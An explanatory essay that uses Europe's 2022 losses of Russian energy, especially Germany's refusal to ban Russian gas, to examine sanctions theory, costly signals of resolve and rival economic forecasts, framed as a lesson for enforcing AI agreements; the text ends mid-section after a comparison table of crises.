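# European energy losses in the 2022 Russia sanctions as evidence of resolve, and what they suggest for enforcing AI agreements

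## Costly sanctions and what they reveal about resolve

Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had been the European Union's main foreign supplier of gas and a large supplier of oil and coal, and over the following year European states lost most of that energy at high cost. They chose only some of these losses. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil in 2022, but it did not ban gas, because Germany refused to, and Russia cut the gas supply itself. A legal ban on Russian gas followed only in 2026. Politicians and analysts often cite the episode as proof that states will pay heavily when they feel threatened, but what it shows about Europe's willingness to pay depends on who chose each loss and what they expected it to cost. This matters for international agreements to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI), because states that sign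 one will need a way to respond to violations, and economic sanctions are an obvious option short of force.

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that governments impose for political ends. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) calls the state or coalition that imposes them the "sender" and the state that faces them the "target". A sender's resolve is how much loss it is willing to accept rather than give way. With energy, it also matters whether the buyers decide to stop purchases, which is an embargo, or the supplier decides to stop deliveries, which is a cut-off.

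Sanctions can have several aims, and Drezner's *Lose-Lose*, a later chapter on the war, describes all of them in the Russian case. Before the invasion the aim was deterrence. Daleep Singh, then US deputy national security advisor, said that the best sanctions are those "that never have to get used". In the first weeks of the war some US and European officials hoped for coercion, meaning that economic pain would make Putin halt the attack. By spring they spoke mainly of denial, which means weakening the target's capacity to act, whatever it decides. A further aim is punishment, which means imposing losses on a violator so that the rule against conquest keeps some force even if that violator never retreats.

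The aim of sanctions affects how much loss a sender can sensibly accept. Coercion may justify a short, severe loss if the target is likely to yield. In denial, the sender makes no demand that the target could meet, so the sanctions have no natural end. *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner, 2026) accordingly lists pain that the sender can sustain among the requirements for denial.

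### Why accepting a cost can be evidence

A government that will stand firm and one that is bluffing can issue the same threat, so an observer learns little from the threat alone. A costly act reveals more, because a bluffing government has less reason to accept the loss. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can use costs to make themselves credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, which uses up money whether or not they later fight. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they would suffer only if they backed down. The usual example is a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking.

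Fearon modelled each signal as a game and drew two main results. First, in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either signal, so those who incur or create the cost always respond when challenged. Second, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The intuition behind the first result is that if irresolute governments could benefit from a less costly version of the signal, they would copy it until nobody believed it. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and treated this as a puzzle for the theory.

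An energy embargo can both sink costs and tie hands. The extra money spent on replacement fuel is a sunk cost, and a law with a fixed end date for imports ties a government's hands because repealing it would be embarrassing. Branislav Slantchev makes the same point about military moves, which often do both at once. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which fall due over time after the signal, and reducible costs, which a government can partly recover if it follows through. A terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship, is somewhat like a reducible cost, since it is expensive to build and pays for itself only if the country stops buying pipeline gas. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

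A survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli Knesset provides some direct evidence that politicians read costs in this way (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018). Both of Fearon's signals affected how leaders and the public judged resolve. But leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were correlated with their foreign policy dispositions rather than their military or political experience. Foreign governments may therefore draw different conclusions about resolve from the same embargo.

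Convincing a target of the sender's resolve also doesn't guarantee concessions. When Drezner tested the signalling account on past sanctions, it could not explain how much targets conceded. A high cost may be strong evidence of the sender's resolve but a poor guide to what the target will do.

### Drezner's conflict expectations model

Drezner's explanation starts from two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, its ally, over new settlements in the occupied territories. This measure was far milder, yet within a year a new Israeli government had agreed to a freeze. Damage to the target therefore can't explain why Israel made concessions and Iraq did not.

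The model adds one variable, conflict expectations: how far two states expect future disputes with each other. The argument then runs as follows.

1. If the target refuses to yield, trade stays broken and both sides lose. Drezner calls this outcome deadlock.
2. A concession moves something of value from target to sender. It may be material, or it may be a reputation for toughness.
3. States that expect many future disputes care about that transfer, because the other side can use it against them next time. They also mind a loss less if the rival loses more.
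4. A sender facing an adversary is therefore willing to accept deadlock at considerable cost to itself. Against an ally it will threaten sanctions only if they would cost it little and the ally a lot.
5. A target facing an adversary resists for the same reason, since yielding hurts now and weakens its hand later. A target facing an ally mostly compares the immediate costs, and often gives in.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these steps fit together. In a deadlock, the sender loses *a* and the target loses *b*. Each side also counts the other's losses as gains to itself with weight *w*, which is high between adversaries and low between allies. The sender will carry out its threat if *w* × *b* is greater than *a*. The target's net loss from deadlock is *b* − *w* × *a*. Its net loss from making a concession worth *x* is *x* + *w* × *x*, because it minds the sender's gain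 as well as its own loss. The largest concession it will make is therefore (*b* − *w* × *a*) / (1 + *w*). The table uses *w* = 1 for adversaries and *w* = 0.1 for allies, with *b* fixed at 15.

| Relationship | Sender's loss | Will the sender carry out the threat? | Largest concession | Drezner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 10 | Yes (15 > 10) | 2.5 | Minor concessions |
| Adversaries | 1 | Yes (15 > 1) | 7 | Moderate concessions |
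| Allies | 10 | No (1.5 < 10) | None | No coercion attempt |
| Allies | 1 | Yes (1.5 > 1) | 13.5 | Significant concessions |

The sanctions paradox is that countries sanction adversaries most readily but win the fewest concessions from them, while the rare sanctions against allies achieve the most.

Drezner tested the model statistically and on Russia's attempts in the 1990s to coerce the other 14 former Soviet states. Russia accepted greater costs to pressure its adversaries among them but got more from its allies. He also compared US efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Korea and North Korea. Sanctions would have hurt both countries badly, but South Korea, an ally, gave way under pressure, while North Korea held out for compensation. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to Russia's sanctions on the former Soviet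 states in the 2000s and found it still useful but less accurate. Russia's pressure also achieved considerably less than before, and they suggest, tentatively, that its neighbours had learned from its earlier successes to diversify their trade and energy links.

Success rates also need careful interpretation. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather yield than be sanctioned has every reason to yield when sanctions are threatened. Senders therefore impose sanctions disproportionately on targets that had already decided to resist.

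Under the model, Russia's resistance to concessions after 2022 was to be expected, so it is not evidence that the senders lacked resolve. A sender may also accept large losses without expecting to change the target's mind, because it values the rival's loss in itself. The model is harder to apply to the senders' own choices. Drezner uses alliance and long rivalry as proxies for whether states expect conflict, and concedes that when a pair of states fits neither description, it is tempting to code their expectations after the fact. Germany and Russia in 2021 were such a pair. Germany belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, but was also waiting to open Nord Stream 2, a second pair of gas pipelines from Russia under the Baltic Sea.

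### What a choice reveals

A simple rule helps to compare one decision with another. Let C be the expected cost, meaning the loss that a sender foresees when it decides. Let S be the value at stake, and let q be how much the sanction improves the odds of protecting it. If protecting the stake is the only benefit, the sender accepts the cost when

q × S ≥ C.

Accepting therefore reveals that S is at least C / q, and refusing reveals that S is below C / q.

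Suppose a government expects an embargo to cost €40 billion and to raise the chance of protecting the stake by 10 percentage points. Its decision shows whether it values the stake at €400 billion or more. If it expects the embargo to raise the chance by only 2 points, the threshold rises to €2 trillion. A refusal is then much weaker evidence of how it values the stake, because even a very committed government might decline to pay €40 billion for so little effect.

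The perceived threat affects both S and q. A graver danger raises S, while its likelihood limits q, since a government that sees a 5 per cent chance of losing the stake can improve its odds by at most 5 percentage points. In the example, that government would have to value the stake at €800 billion or more to justify the embargo. Governments can therefore agree on how terrible an outcome would be but disagree about paying to prevent it if they disagree about how likely it is.

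The rule uses the cost that the government expected. If the embargo was expected to cost €40 billion but ends up costing €100 billion, the decision still reveals a stake of at least €400 billion, and the extra €60 billion is a forecasting error. The minimum stake is also the same if the embargo ends up costing €10 billion. Later accounts of what a sanction cost help show whether the forecast was sensible, but they cannot replace the forecast in the rule.

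A cost that the target imposes is not by itself evidence of the sender's resolve, because the sender did not choose it. A buyer whose gas is cut off suffers the same shortage whether it is resolute or not. It shows resolve only if it could end the shortage by giving way and declines. There was some evidence of this kind in 2022. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how Russia cut deliveries selectively while offering Germany the unopened Nord Stream 2 as a way out of the feared gas crisis. Germany did not take the offer, and Drezner notes that EU assistance to Ukraine continued throughout the pressure. These refusals to yield are evidence of resolve, but the relevant cost is that of holding out, which differs from the cost of an embargo.

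Senders may also accept losses for reasons that have little to do with protecting the immediate stake. They may want to uphold a norm. Drezner (2024), in *Asking the Wrong Questions About Sanctioning Russia*, defends the sanctions partly on the ground that states that annex territory by force should be penalized, though he thinks it absurd to expect sanctions to drive Russia out of Ukraine. Senders may also want to protect their reputation. Van Bergeijk (2022), in *Sanctions Against the Russian War*, argued that the EU could influence the Kremlin only by restoring its credibility as a user of strong sanctions, and that this would require a boycott of Russian energy. In a simulation by Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), the 2024 sanctions package could have deterred the invasion if the senders had credibly announced it in 2021. Finally, governments may be responding to voters who simply want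 them to do something.

The threshold falls to (C − R) / q, where R is the total benefit the sender expects whether or not the sanction protects the stake, including harm to a rival. If R is €25 billion, the government in the example needs to value the stake at only €150 billion. Outsiders can rarely measure R or q, so the rule gives only rough bounds. It is most useful when one government faced several choices with different costs. If a government bans a fuel it can replace cheaply but keeps buying one it cannot, those choices give both a lower and an upper bound on what it will pay, provided that the two bans would have done similar good.

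### Europe's dependence before the invasion

Europe faced choices of this kind in 2021, because some of its Russian fuels were much easier to replace than others. Moll and colleagues' figures for Germany show how much each fuel mattered. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Fuel | Share of German primary energy, 2021 | Russian share of that fuel | Russian fuel as a share of all German energy |
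|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 31.8% | 34% | 10.8% |
| Natural gas | 26.7% | 55% | 14.7% |
| Coal | 17.9% | 26% | 4.7% |
| All energy | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The 55 per cent figure for gas dates from 2020, and the share was somewhat lower in 2021. Even so, gas made up about half of the energy Germany bought from Russia, and it was the hardest part to replace. Oil and coal can be shipped from many countries, but Germany's gas arrived by pipeline and the country had no LNG terminal. For Europe as a whole, The Strategy Bridge's *Does Economic Deterrence Work* puts Russia's share of gas imports before the invasion at almost half.

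The European gas market was under strain well before the war. According to Moll and colleagues, Russia withheld almost 20 per cent of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe during 2021, and Gazprom, its state gas company, kept Germany's largest storage site nearly empty. The price of gas rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to a peak near €150 in December. Governments considering a gas embargo in early 2022 therefore already faced low stocks and high prices.

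European governments had faced a smaller version of the choice in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and stirred up a war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. The EU and the United States imposed sanctions on finance, arms and oil technology but did not restrict gas supplies. In March of that year, the American commentator Walter Russell Mead mocked the West's "awesome display of resolve", observing that Germany would go on buying gas and France would go on delivering warships. The severe measures came slowly, and Drezner recounts that the EU became more willing to act only after Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July.

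*The price of opulence* (2015) attributes the weak response to shared interests in the gas market. Direct customers wanted to keep their supply, and other member states benefited from trading with them. Europe had let its dependence grow since 2004, and by 2011 Russia provided about 21 per cent of the EU's total energy. In terms of the rule, this explanation implies a high C. But q was probably low too, since Russia already held Crimea and sanctions seldom make a state give up conquered land. The decision to spare gas in 2014 is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to Ukraine than it looks.

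Moscow may have read the Western response to the annexation of Crimea less charitably. Hybrid CoE's *Sanctions against Russia* (2022), from a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats, argues that sanctions which arrived months after the annexation failed to establish Western credibility. Obama administration officials have since claimed that the threat to expel all Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system behind most international payments, did work. Drezner finds this hard to verify and notes that any such effect did not last. According to The Strategy Bridge, one of Russia's misjudgements before 2022 was the belief that reliance on gas would make Europe hesitate, as it had over Crimea. That belief had some basis, because in the weeks before the invasion the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, repeatedly wavered over whether Germany would suspend even Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that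 had yet to deliver any gas.

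## Germany's decision not to ban Russian gas in 2022

Scholz stopped wavering over Nord Stream 2 in February 2022, when Germany halted the certification the pipeline needed to open. Giving up the gas already arriving through other pipelines was much harder. By the end of March, the United States had banned Russian oil, gas and coal, and Britain planned to stop importing Russian oil within the year, according to the German Council of Economic Experts' *Effects of a possible end to energy supplies from Russia* (2022). By then, Germans were arguing over whether their country could afford to do the same.

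### The embargo debate

On 7 March nine economists published *Was wäre, wenn* ("What if") (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), a paper on what would happen to Germany if Russian energy stopped, whether through an embargo or a cut-off. They predicted that gross domestic product (GDP) would be 0.5 to 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss they called substantial but manageable. They advised starting any embargo early, so that firms could use the summer to adapt. Tooze recounts that a day later the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of science, also concluded that the economy could handle an immediate stop, though it saw possible shortages the following winter. Moritz Schularick, one of the nine, then called for an immediate embargo on Russian gas, oil and coal. In *A Debate Between Economists Moritz Schularick and Achim Wambach* (2022), he put the cost at 3 per cent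 of GDP, or about €120 billion.

Scholz replied on 27 March on Germany's main political talk show. In the transcript, *Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz during Anne Will Show on German TV* (2022), he argued that Putin could not use the money from energy sales because of the sanctions on Russia's central bank. He added that many of those calling for a ban still imported Russian energy. But his main argument was that if the imports stopped overnight, entire branches of industry would have to shut down. When the host said that many economists disagreed, he answered that they were wrong and that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

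Scholz also argued that even if world markets held enough gas, Germany would need pipelines and terminals to import it, and other countries would want to use the same ones. The host asked whether Germany was therefore prepared for Putin to turn off the gas but unable to turn it off itself. Scholz said that it was prepared, and repeated that industries would close.

Companies and unions gave similar warnings that week. Michael Vassiliadis, head of the chemical workers' union, predicted that Europe's industrial production chains would rapidly collapse, and the big industrial unions expected steel, chemical and paper plants to close within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *German Unions Warn Russian Energy Embargo Would Shutter Industry* (2022). Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. He thought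 replacing Russian gas would take four to five years, Clean Energy Wire reported. On 18 April the national federations of employers and unions jointly opposed a rapid gas embargo, warning of shutdowns and lasting job losses, the Associated Press reported.

These groups knew a great deal about industrial processes, but their members would also have borne much of the cost. BASF had a further interest because its oil and gas subsidiary, Wintershall Dea, had helped to finance the Nord Stream pipelines and still had a stake in three Russian gas projects (Fortune 2022). Vassiliadis sat on BASF's supervisory board. In March BASF warned that it would halt its huge Ludwigshafen complex if it received less than half the gas it needed, according to *BASF warns of output cuts if gas supply halved* (Argus Media 2022), but by late July it expected to keep the site running even if the government declared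 a gas emergency, according to *BASF expects to continue Ludwigshafen production in gas emergency* (Brown 2022). Both statements could hold if BASF expected rationing to leave it more than half the gas it needed, but that would be a much milder scenario than the one it had warned about.

In April the government decided against an immediate embargo. It planned instead to stop buying Russian coal and oil by the end of 2022 and Russian gas by the end of 2024. Several other EU governments also opposed a gas ban. Almost half of the gas that Germany bought from Russia went on to other European countries, so a German embargo would have affected them too.

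### The "What if" calculation

Much of the dispute was about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can replace a scarce input with others. If the elasticity is zero, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of gas, and a fifth less gas means a fifth less output. Economists call this Leontief production.

The simplest version of the model treats Germany as one large producer. Let *Y* be output and *G* the gas supply, each as a fraction of its normal level. Let α be the normal share of gas in national spending and σ the elasticity of substitution. If labour, capital and all other inputs stay the same, then

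Y = [α × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Gas normally accounts for about 1 per cent of German spending, so α is 0.01. Moll and colleagues use the example of a 20 per cent fall in supply with an elasticity of 0.05:

1. The inner exponent is (0.05 − 1) / 0.05 = −19.
2. Raising 0.8 to the power −19 gives about 69.4.
3. The bracket is then 0.01 × 69.4 + 0.99, or about 1.684.
4. The outer exponent is −1/19, so *Y* is about 0.973.

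Output falls by 2.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the elasticity is zero. Because gas is a small share of the economy, a little flexibility prevents most of the loss.

The March paper assumed a larger shortage, of about 30 per cent. Russia supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas, and the paper assumed that other suppliers could replace 5 percentage points of this and that switching power stations from gas to coal would free almost 20 more. It set the elasticity at 0.1, which was cautious compared with the average of about 0.18 that a survey of past studies had found for gas within a year. The table applies the formula to both shortages.

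| Elasticity of substitution | Output loss if gas falls by 20% | Output loss if gas falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The paper's worst case was the 2.3 per cent in the third row, which it rounded up to 3 per cent to allow for effects it left out. The paper also used a detailed model of trade between 40 countries and 30 sectors, which gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. In that model, German firms could import gas-intensive goods, such as ammonia, instead of making them at home.

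The table also shows that the estimated loss depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody could measure well. With a 30 per cent shortage, reducing the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 2.3 to 11.3 per cent. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues acknowledged in *What if*, the English version of the paper, that past data provide little evidence about the elasticity when the change is this large. Scholz therefore had some reason to distrust the models, but that reason applied equally to models that predicted disaster.

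The economists had two good reasons to doubt the lowest elasticities. First, such low values imply absurd prices. With an elasticity of 0.05 and a 30 per cent shortage, gas would absorb about 90 per cent of national spending under the formula, and firms and households would surely find ways to use less long before that. Even an elasticity of 0.1 implies a share of 20 per cent. Second, a whole economy is more flexible than a single factory. A glassworks may be unable to run without gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad or use another material. Managers who reported that their own plants had no alternative could therefore be right and still overestimate the national loss.

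### The rival forecasts

Moll and colleagues later gave their own forecast as 1 to 3 per cent and contrasted it with forecasts of 6 to 12 per cent that unions and business associations paid for. The lowest of these came from the IMK, a union-funded institute. Its report *Ukraine-Krieg erschwert Erholung nach Pandemie* (Behringer, Dullien and colleagues, 2022) examined several scenarios for the war's effect on growth. The highest came from the economist Tom Krebs, in a study commissioned by the trade union federation, and from Prognos, a consultancy working for the Bavarian Industry Association.

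Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, estimated that an embargo on Russian gas starting in May 2022 would reduce Germany's GDP by 5.2 to 12 per cent. He projected a gap of 290 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 32 per cent of annual gas use. Power producers could save 105 TWh and buildings 55 TWh, so industry would have to do without 130 TWh, more than half of its usual supply. Krebs assumed that six industries, including chemicals, metals and glass, had few short-run alternatives to gas, and he put their lost production at 1.6 per cent of GDP. He multiplied this by between 2 and 5 to account for disruption further along the supply chain, which gave 3.2 to 8 per cent, then added 2 to 4 percentage points for weaker demand. In a second scenario, with more gas from elsewhere, the total loss was 3.2 to 7 per cent.

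Krebs assumed a smaller gas shortage than Bachmann and colleagues did. After savings in power generation, households and firms had to do without 185 TWh in his analysis and about 270 TWh in theirs. They disagreed about the effects of a shortage. Krebs thought that German manufacturers depended on specialized materials they could not quickly import. He also expected the state to ration gas, and argued that models of competitive markets would then be misleading. This objection is reasonable, because rationed gas might not go to the firms that needed it most.

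Krebs was also right that a fall in demand could add to the loss. The March paper's model left out this effect, as the paper acknowledged, but a later study by one of its authors included it and still found a loss of about 3 per cent. Krebs's supply-chain multiplier is harder to assess, since he conceded that there was little evidence on sudden disruptions of this kind. The choice between a multiplier of 2 and one of 5 alone accounts for almost 5 percentage points of his range.

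Forecasters without a stake in industry also expected larger losses than Bachmann and colleagues did. The Bundesbank (2022), Germany's central bank, estimated that GDP could fall up to 5 per cent below its baseline. In April a group of leading research institutes predicted a loss of 5.3 per cent in 2023. Prognos' *Halt to Russian gas supply* (2022) has the highest figure, 12.7 per cent, but this is a share of six months' output, equal to roughly 6 per cent of a year's output.

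| Forecast | Date in 2022 | Predicted loss | Who produced or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | 7 March | 0.5–3% over a year | Academic economists |
| Behringer and colleagues | 29 March | 6% in 2022 | Union-funded institute |
| Bundesbank | April | Up to 5% in 2022 | Central bank |
| Research institutes' joint forecast | April | 0.8% in 2022, 5.3% in 2023 | Research institutes |
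| Krebs | May, revised July | 5.2–12% over a year | Trade unions |
| Prognos | June | 12.7% over six months | Employers |

*Review of other studies* (2022), an appendix to the "What if" paper, disputes the IMK's estimate of 6 per cent. To simulate a ban, the institute had raised the price of gas to €900 per megawatt-hour, about 45 times its earlier level, yet gas use in its model fell by less than 15 per cent. Spending on gas would have reached perhaps a quarter of GDP or more. The review also notes that all these losses are measured against an economy that would otherwise have grown. The Bundesbank's scenario, for instance, implied that GDP would be just under 2 per cent lower than in 2021, compared with a fall of 4.5 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020.

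The two forecasts of 12 per cent appeared after the April decision, so they can't have caused it. When the government decided, the published estimates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. The economics ministry had made its own calculations, but Tooze noted in March that it was keeping them private. In public, ministers described a worse outcome than any of the published forecasts. Robert Habeck, the economics minister, spoke of mass unemployment and poverty, and Scholz spoke of the loss of millions of jobs.

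### Russia's cut-off

On 31 March Putin decreed that foreign buyers must pay for Russian gas in roubles, which broke the terms of existing contracts and threatened to weaken the financial sanctions. Germany had activated its emergency gas plan the day before, when the demand was already expected. The G7 rejected the demand, but European governments were reluctant to give their companies clear instructions.

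Gazprom then stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. Russia also stopped the flow to Germany through the Yamal pipeline, which crosses Poland, citing Polish sanctions. In mid-June it cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main direct route to Germany, to 40 per cent. On 23 June Germany moved to the second of the three levels in its emergency plan. Russia later cut the flow to 20 per cent and stopped it completely on 31 August.

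Ten days later Scholz said that Germany and Europe could weather a complete halt to Russian gas (Henning 2022, *Scholz says Germany is prepared for Russian gas halt*). On 26 September underwater explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2. When Moll and colleagues wrote in late 2023, nobody had established who was responsible. The explosions ended direct pipeline deliveries from Russia to Germany for good, and Russia's share of German gas had by then fallen from about half to zero.

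Germany therefore lost the gas within five months of refusing to ban it, and got through the winter with only a mild contraction.

### What the refusal shows about German resolve

By the rule set out earlier, refusing an embargo shows only that a government values the stake at less than C / q, the expected cost divided by the improvement in the odds. Suppose that the German government expected to lose €120 billion, Schularick's figure for a 3 per cent loss, and that an embargo would have raised the chance of protecting Ukraine by 10 percentage points. Refusing then shows that the government valued protecting Ukraine at less than €1.2 trillion. If it expected a 12 per cent loss, or €480 billion, the limit rises to €4.8 trillion, more than Germany produces in a year. Its refusal therefore reveals less about its resolve if it expected a larger loss.

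The government also doubted that q was large. Scholz's claim that Putin could not use the money implies that an embargo would have had almost no effect on the war. His claim is doubtful, because a state that could not use new income would have little reason to keep selling gas. VCI (2022), the chemical industry association, argued more carefully that the benefit of an embargo was uncertain, while the damage to German industry was certain and would exceed the damage to Putin. If an embargo would have improved the odds by only 2 percentage points, a loss of €120 billion would be worth accepting only for a stake of €6 trillion or more.

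The refusal is somewhat more revealing because Russia might have cut off the gas anyway, so the relevant cost is only what an embargo would have added. Scholz said he had been asking his government since December to prepare for a cut-off. If he thought there was an even chance of an equally costly one, an embargo would have added only €60 billion to the expected loss in the first example, and the limit would fall to €600 billion.

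The best defence of the decision is that Germany gained by waiting. Joint Economic Forecast's *On the Threat of a Gas Gap in Germany* (2022) compares a stop in April with one in early summer. In April German storage sites were 30 per cent full, and the middle result of the simulations was a shortage of 35.5 TWh in 2023. By June storage had reached 58 per cent, and the middle result showed no shortage. The simulations still gave a 20 per cent chance of a gap of at least 23.8 TWh, and the worst case was a gap of almost 160 TWh, with direct losses of €283 billion. Moll and colleagues later calculated that Germany could have managed without the extra Russian gas, but ministers could not have known this in April.

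Another defence is that a deep recession could have turned Germans against helping Ukraine at all, and sanctions meant to weaken Russia over several years would need voters to tolerate them for just as long. *Freiwillige Wirtschaftskrise*, a piece opposing an embargo in the newsletter Geld für die Welt, warned that mass unemployment would benefit the far-right AfD. On this view, a government could refuse an embargo because it wanted to sustain its other commitments.

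Germany did accept some economic losses, though much smaller ones than it expected from an immediate gas embargo. Giving up Nord Stream 2 cost fairly little while other gas was still flowing, but refusing Russia's offer to open it became more expensive as deliveries fell. The government also moved quickly to build LNG terminals and committed to phasing out Russian energy.

Germany's other choices in those months are stronger evidence against its resolve than its refusal to ban Russian gas. A government that wanted an embargo but feared the cost had good reason to reduce that cost. In March, Bachmann and colleagues had urged Germany to encourage gas saving at once, even if no embargo was imminent, and had proposed a levy on gas to keep prices high. Yet the national campaign to save gas began only in June, and Krebs, who had warned of the dangers of an embargo, complained in July that there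 was still no coherent plan to reduce consumption. Moll and colleagues write that many observers thought Germany was more hesitant than it might have been about aid to Ukraine and other sanctions, partly because it feared that Russia would retaliate by cutting off the gas.

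## What the loss of Russian gas cost Germany

Russia cut off the gas anyway, and the following winter was a rough test of the forecasts. Moll and colleagues studied the adjustment from July 2022 to March 2023. Two of the three had co-written the "What if" paper, so they were partly judging their own prediction.

### How Germany replaced the gas

Compared with the same months of 2019 to 2021, Germany lost Russian deliveries equal to 41 per cent of its normal gas use. It also put extra gas equal to about 10 per cent of normal use into storage, partly because Gazprom had left some sites nearly empty. Germany covered both with additional imports from other countries, equal to about 33 per cent of normal use, and a 20 per cent reduction in consumption. Of the additional imports, Norway provided gas equal to 16 per cent of normal use, and LNG from countries such as the United States and Qatar accounted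 for 13 per cent. Most of the LNG came through Belgium, the Netherlands and France, since Germany's first terminal opened only on 17 December.

The table shows where consumption fell. Its last column gives the savings that the "What if" economists predicted in an August 2022 follow-up paper.

| Gas users | Normal use, July–March (TWh) | Use in 2022/23 (TWh) | Reduction | Reduction expected in August 2022 |
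|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | 17% | 16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | 2% | 45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | 20% | 25% |

The forecast for power stations was badly wrong. Repairs at French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower left Europe short of electricity, so gas-fired plants ran almost as much as usual. The March paper made the same mistake, but it also greatly underestimated how much gas other suppliers could provide, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. In a Brookings interview, Moll said he was surprised by how much gas Germany found elsewhere.

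Other EU countries also used less gas, which left more for Germany. Gas use fell by 18 per cent across the EU, including in countries that had bought little from Russia. Zachmann told the same interviewer he was surprised that member states kept their borders open to gas exports after discussing closing them.

German industry cut its gas use by a quarter, but its output fell by much less. Production in energy-intensive branches, such as chemicals, paper, glass and metals, fell by close to 20 per cent, while other industries declined only slightly. The energy-intensive branches make up about 16 per cent of industrial production, so their decline reduced the total by roughly 3 per cent. Factories further down the supply chain imported the materials they needed, although industry leaders had predicted that shortages would force them to close. BASF cut ammonia production at Ludwigshafen, made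 ammonia at its plants abroad and bought more from other countries.

Seeliger (2023) confirmed in *German industrial gas* that Germany had no supply shortfall. GDP grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, mostly before the summer. It shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter, fell very slightly in the first quarter of 2023 and then stagnated.

### Whether Germany could have stopped in April

Germany kept buying Russian gas for five months after the embargo debate, and defenders of that decision say the gas got the country through the winter. Moll and colleagues tested this claim with a simple subtraction.

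1. At the end of the winter, German storage sites held about 160 TWh, or 65 per cent of their capacity.
2. Between April and August 2022, Germany had used or stored about 100 TWh of Russian gas, equal to 40 per cent of capacity.
3. Without that gas, and with everything else unchanged, the sites would have ended the winter with about 60 TWh, or 25 per cent.

The lowest storage level in earlier years was 35 TWh, in March 2018. Storage would not have run out sooner either, because an April embargo would have started just as people turned off their heating. Moll and colleagues consider 25 per cent a lower bound. Higher prices would have led people to save more gas, and an extra saving of only 2 per cent would have raised the level to 33 per cent. In October and November, German storage was so full that it could hardly take more gas, and LNG tankers queued off Europe's coasts. An embargo would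 have left room in storage for some of their cargo.

The subtraction leaves out prices, however. Krebs (2023) argued in *The Energy Crisis in Germany* that an immediate embargo would probably have pushed gas above €300 per megawatt-hour by May and kept it there until the winter. The subtraction also assumes that Germany's other suppliers would have delivered as much as they did. If the whole EU had stopped buying Russian gas in April, Germany's neighbours would have bid for the same replacement gas several months earlier.

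*Sudden Stop* (Güntner, Reif and Wolters, 2024) gives the optimists some independent statistical support. It uses monthly data from 1999 to 2022 to separate the effects of gas supply from those of demand, then simulates a complete stop of Russian gas in April 2022. In the simulation, import prices rose only moderately and temporarily above their actual path, and the loss of output was also moderate. The paper calls these effects a lower bound, because the simulation assumes that firms could have found substitutes as easily as they did that summer.

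The weather mattered more. Reif, Güntner and Wolters (2024) warned in a summary for the Bundesbank, *How the German natural gas market responds to supply and demand shocks*, that an April stop followed by a cold winter might have emptied storage completely. Moll and colleagues similarly estimate that a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to consumption, enough to use up their entire 60 TWh reserve.

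Estimates of how much mild weather helped depend on the baseline. Moll and colleagues counted heating degree days, which measure how cold it gets and for how long. Allowing for the warming climate, they expected about 2,850 in 2022, but there were 2,736. The difference saved 18 TWh, or 13 per cent of that year's total reduction in gas use. Krebs cites an analysis by economic research institutes that compared 2022 with 2021, the coldest year since 2013, and attributed about a third of the reduction to the weather. The first comparison is the better guide to how lucky Germany was. But ministers deciding in April also had to consider the possibility of a cold winter, so an embargo would have been risky, though Germany would probably have managed.

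### Krebs's critique

Krebs, who had made one of the gloomiest forecasts, disputes that the loss was mild. He argues that the right comparison is with the growth Germany would have had without the crisis, which he took from the research institutes' joint forecast of spring 2022. One year into the crisis, GDP was 4.3 per cent below that forecast. He then applied the same method to two earlier crises.

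| Crisis | Output below forecast after one year | Real wages below forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Energy crisis, 2022–23 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

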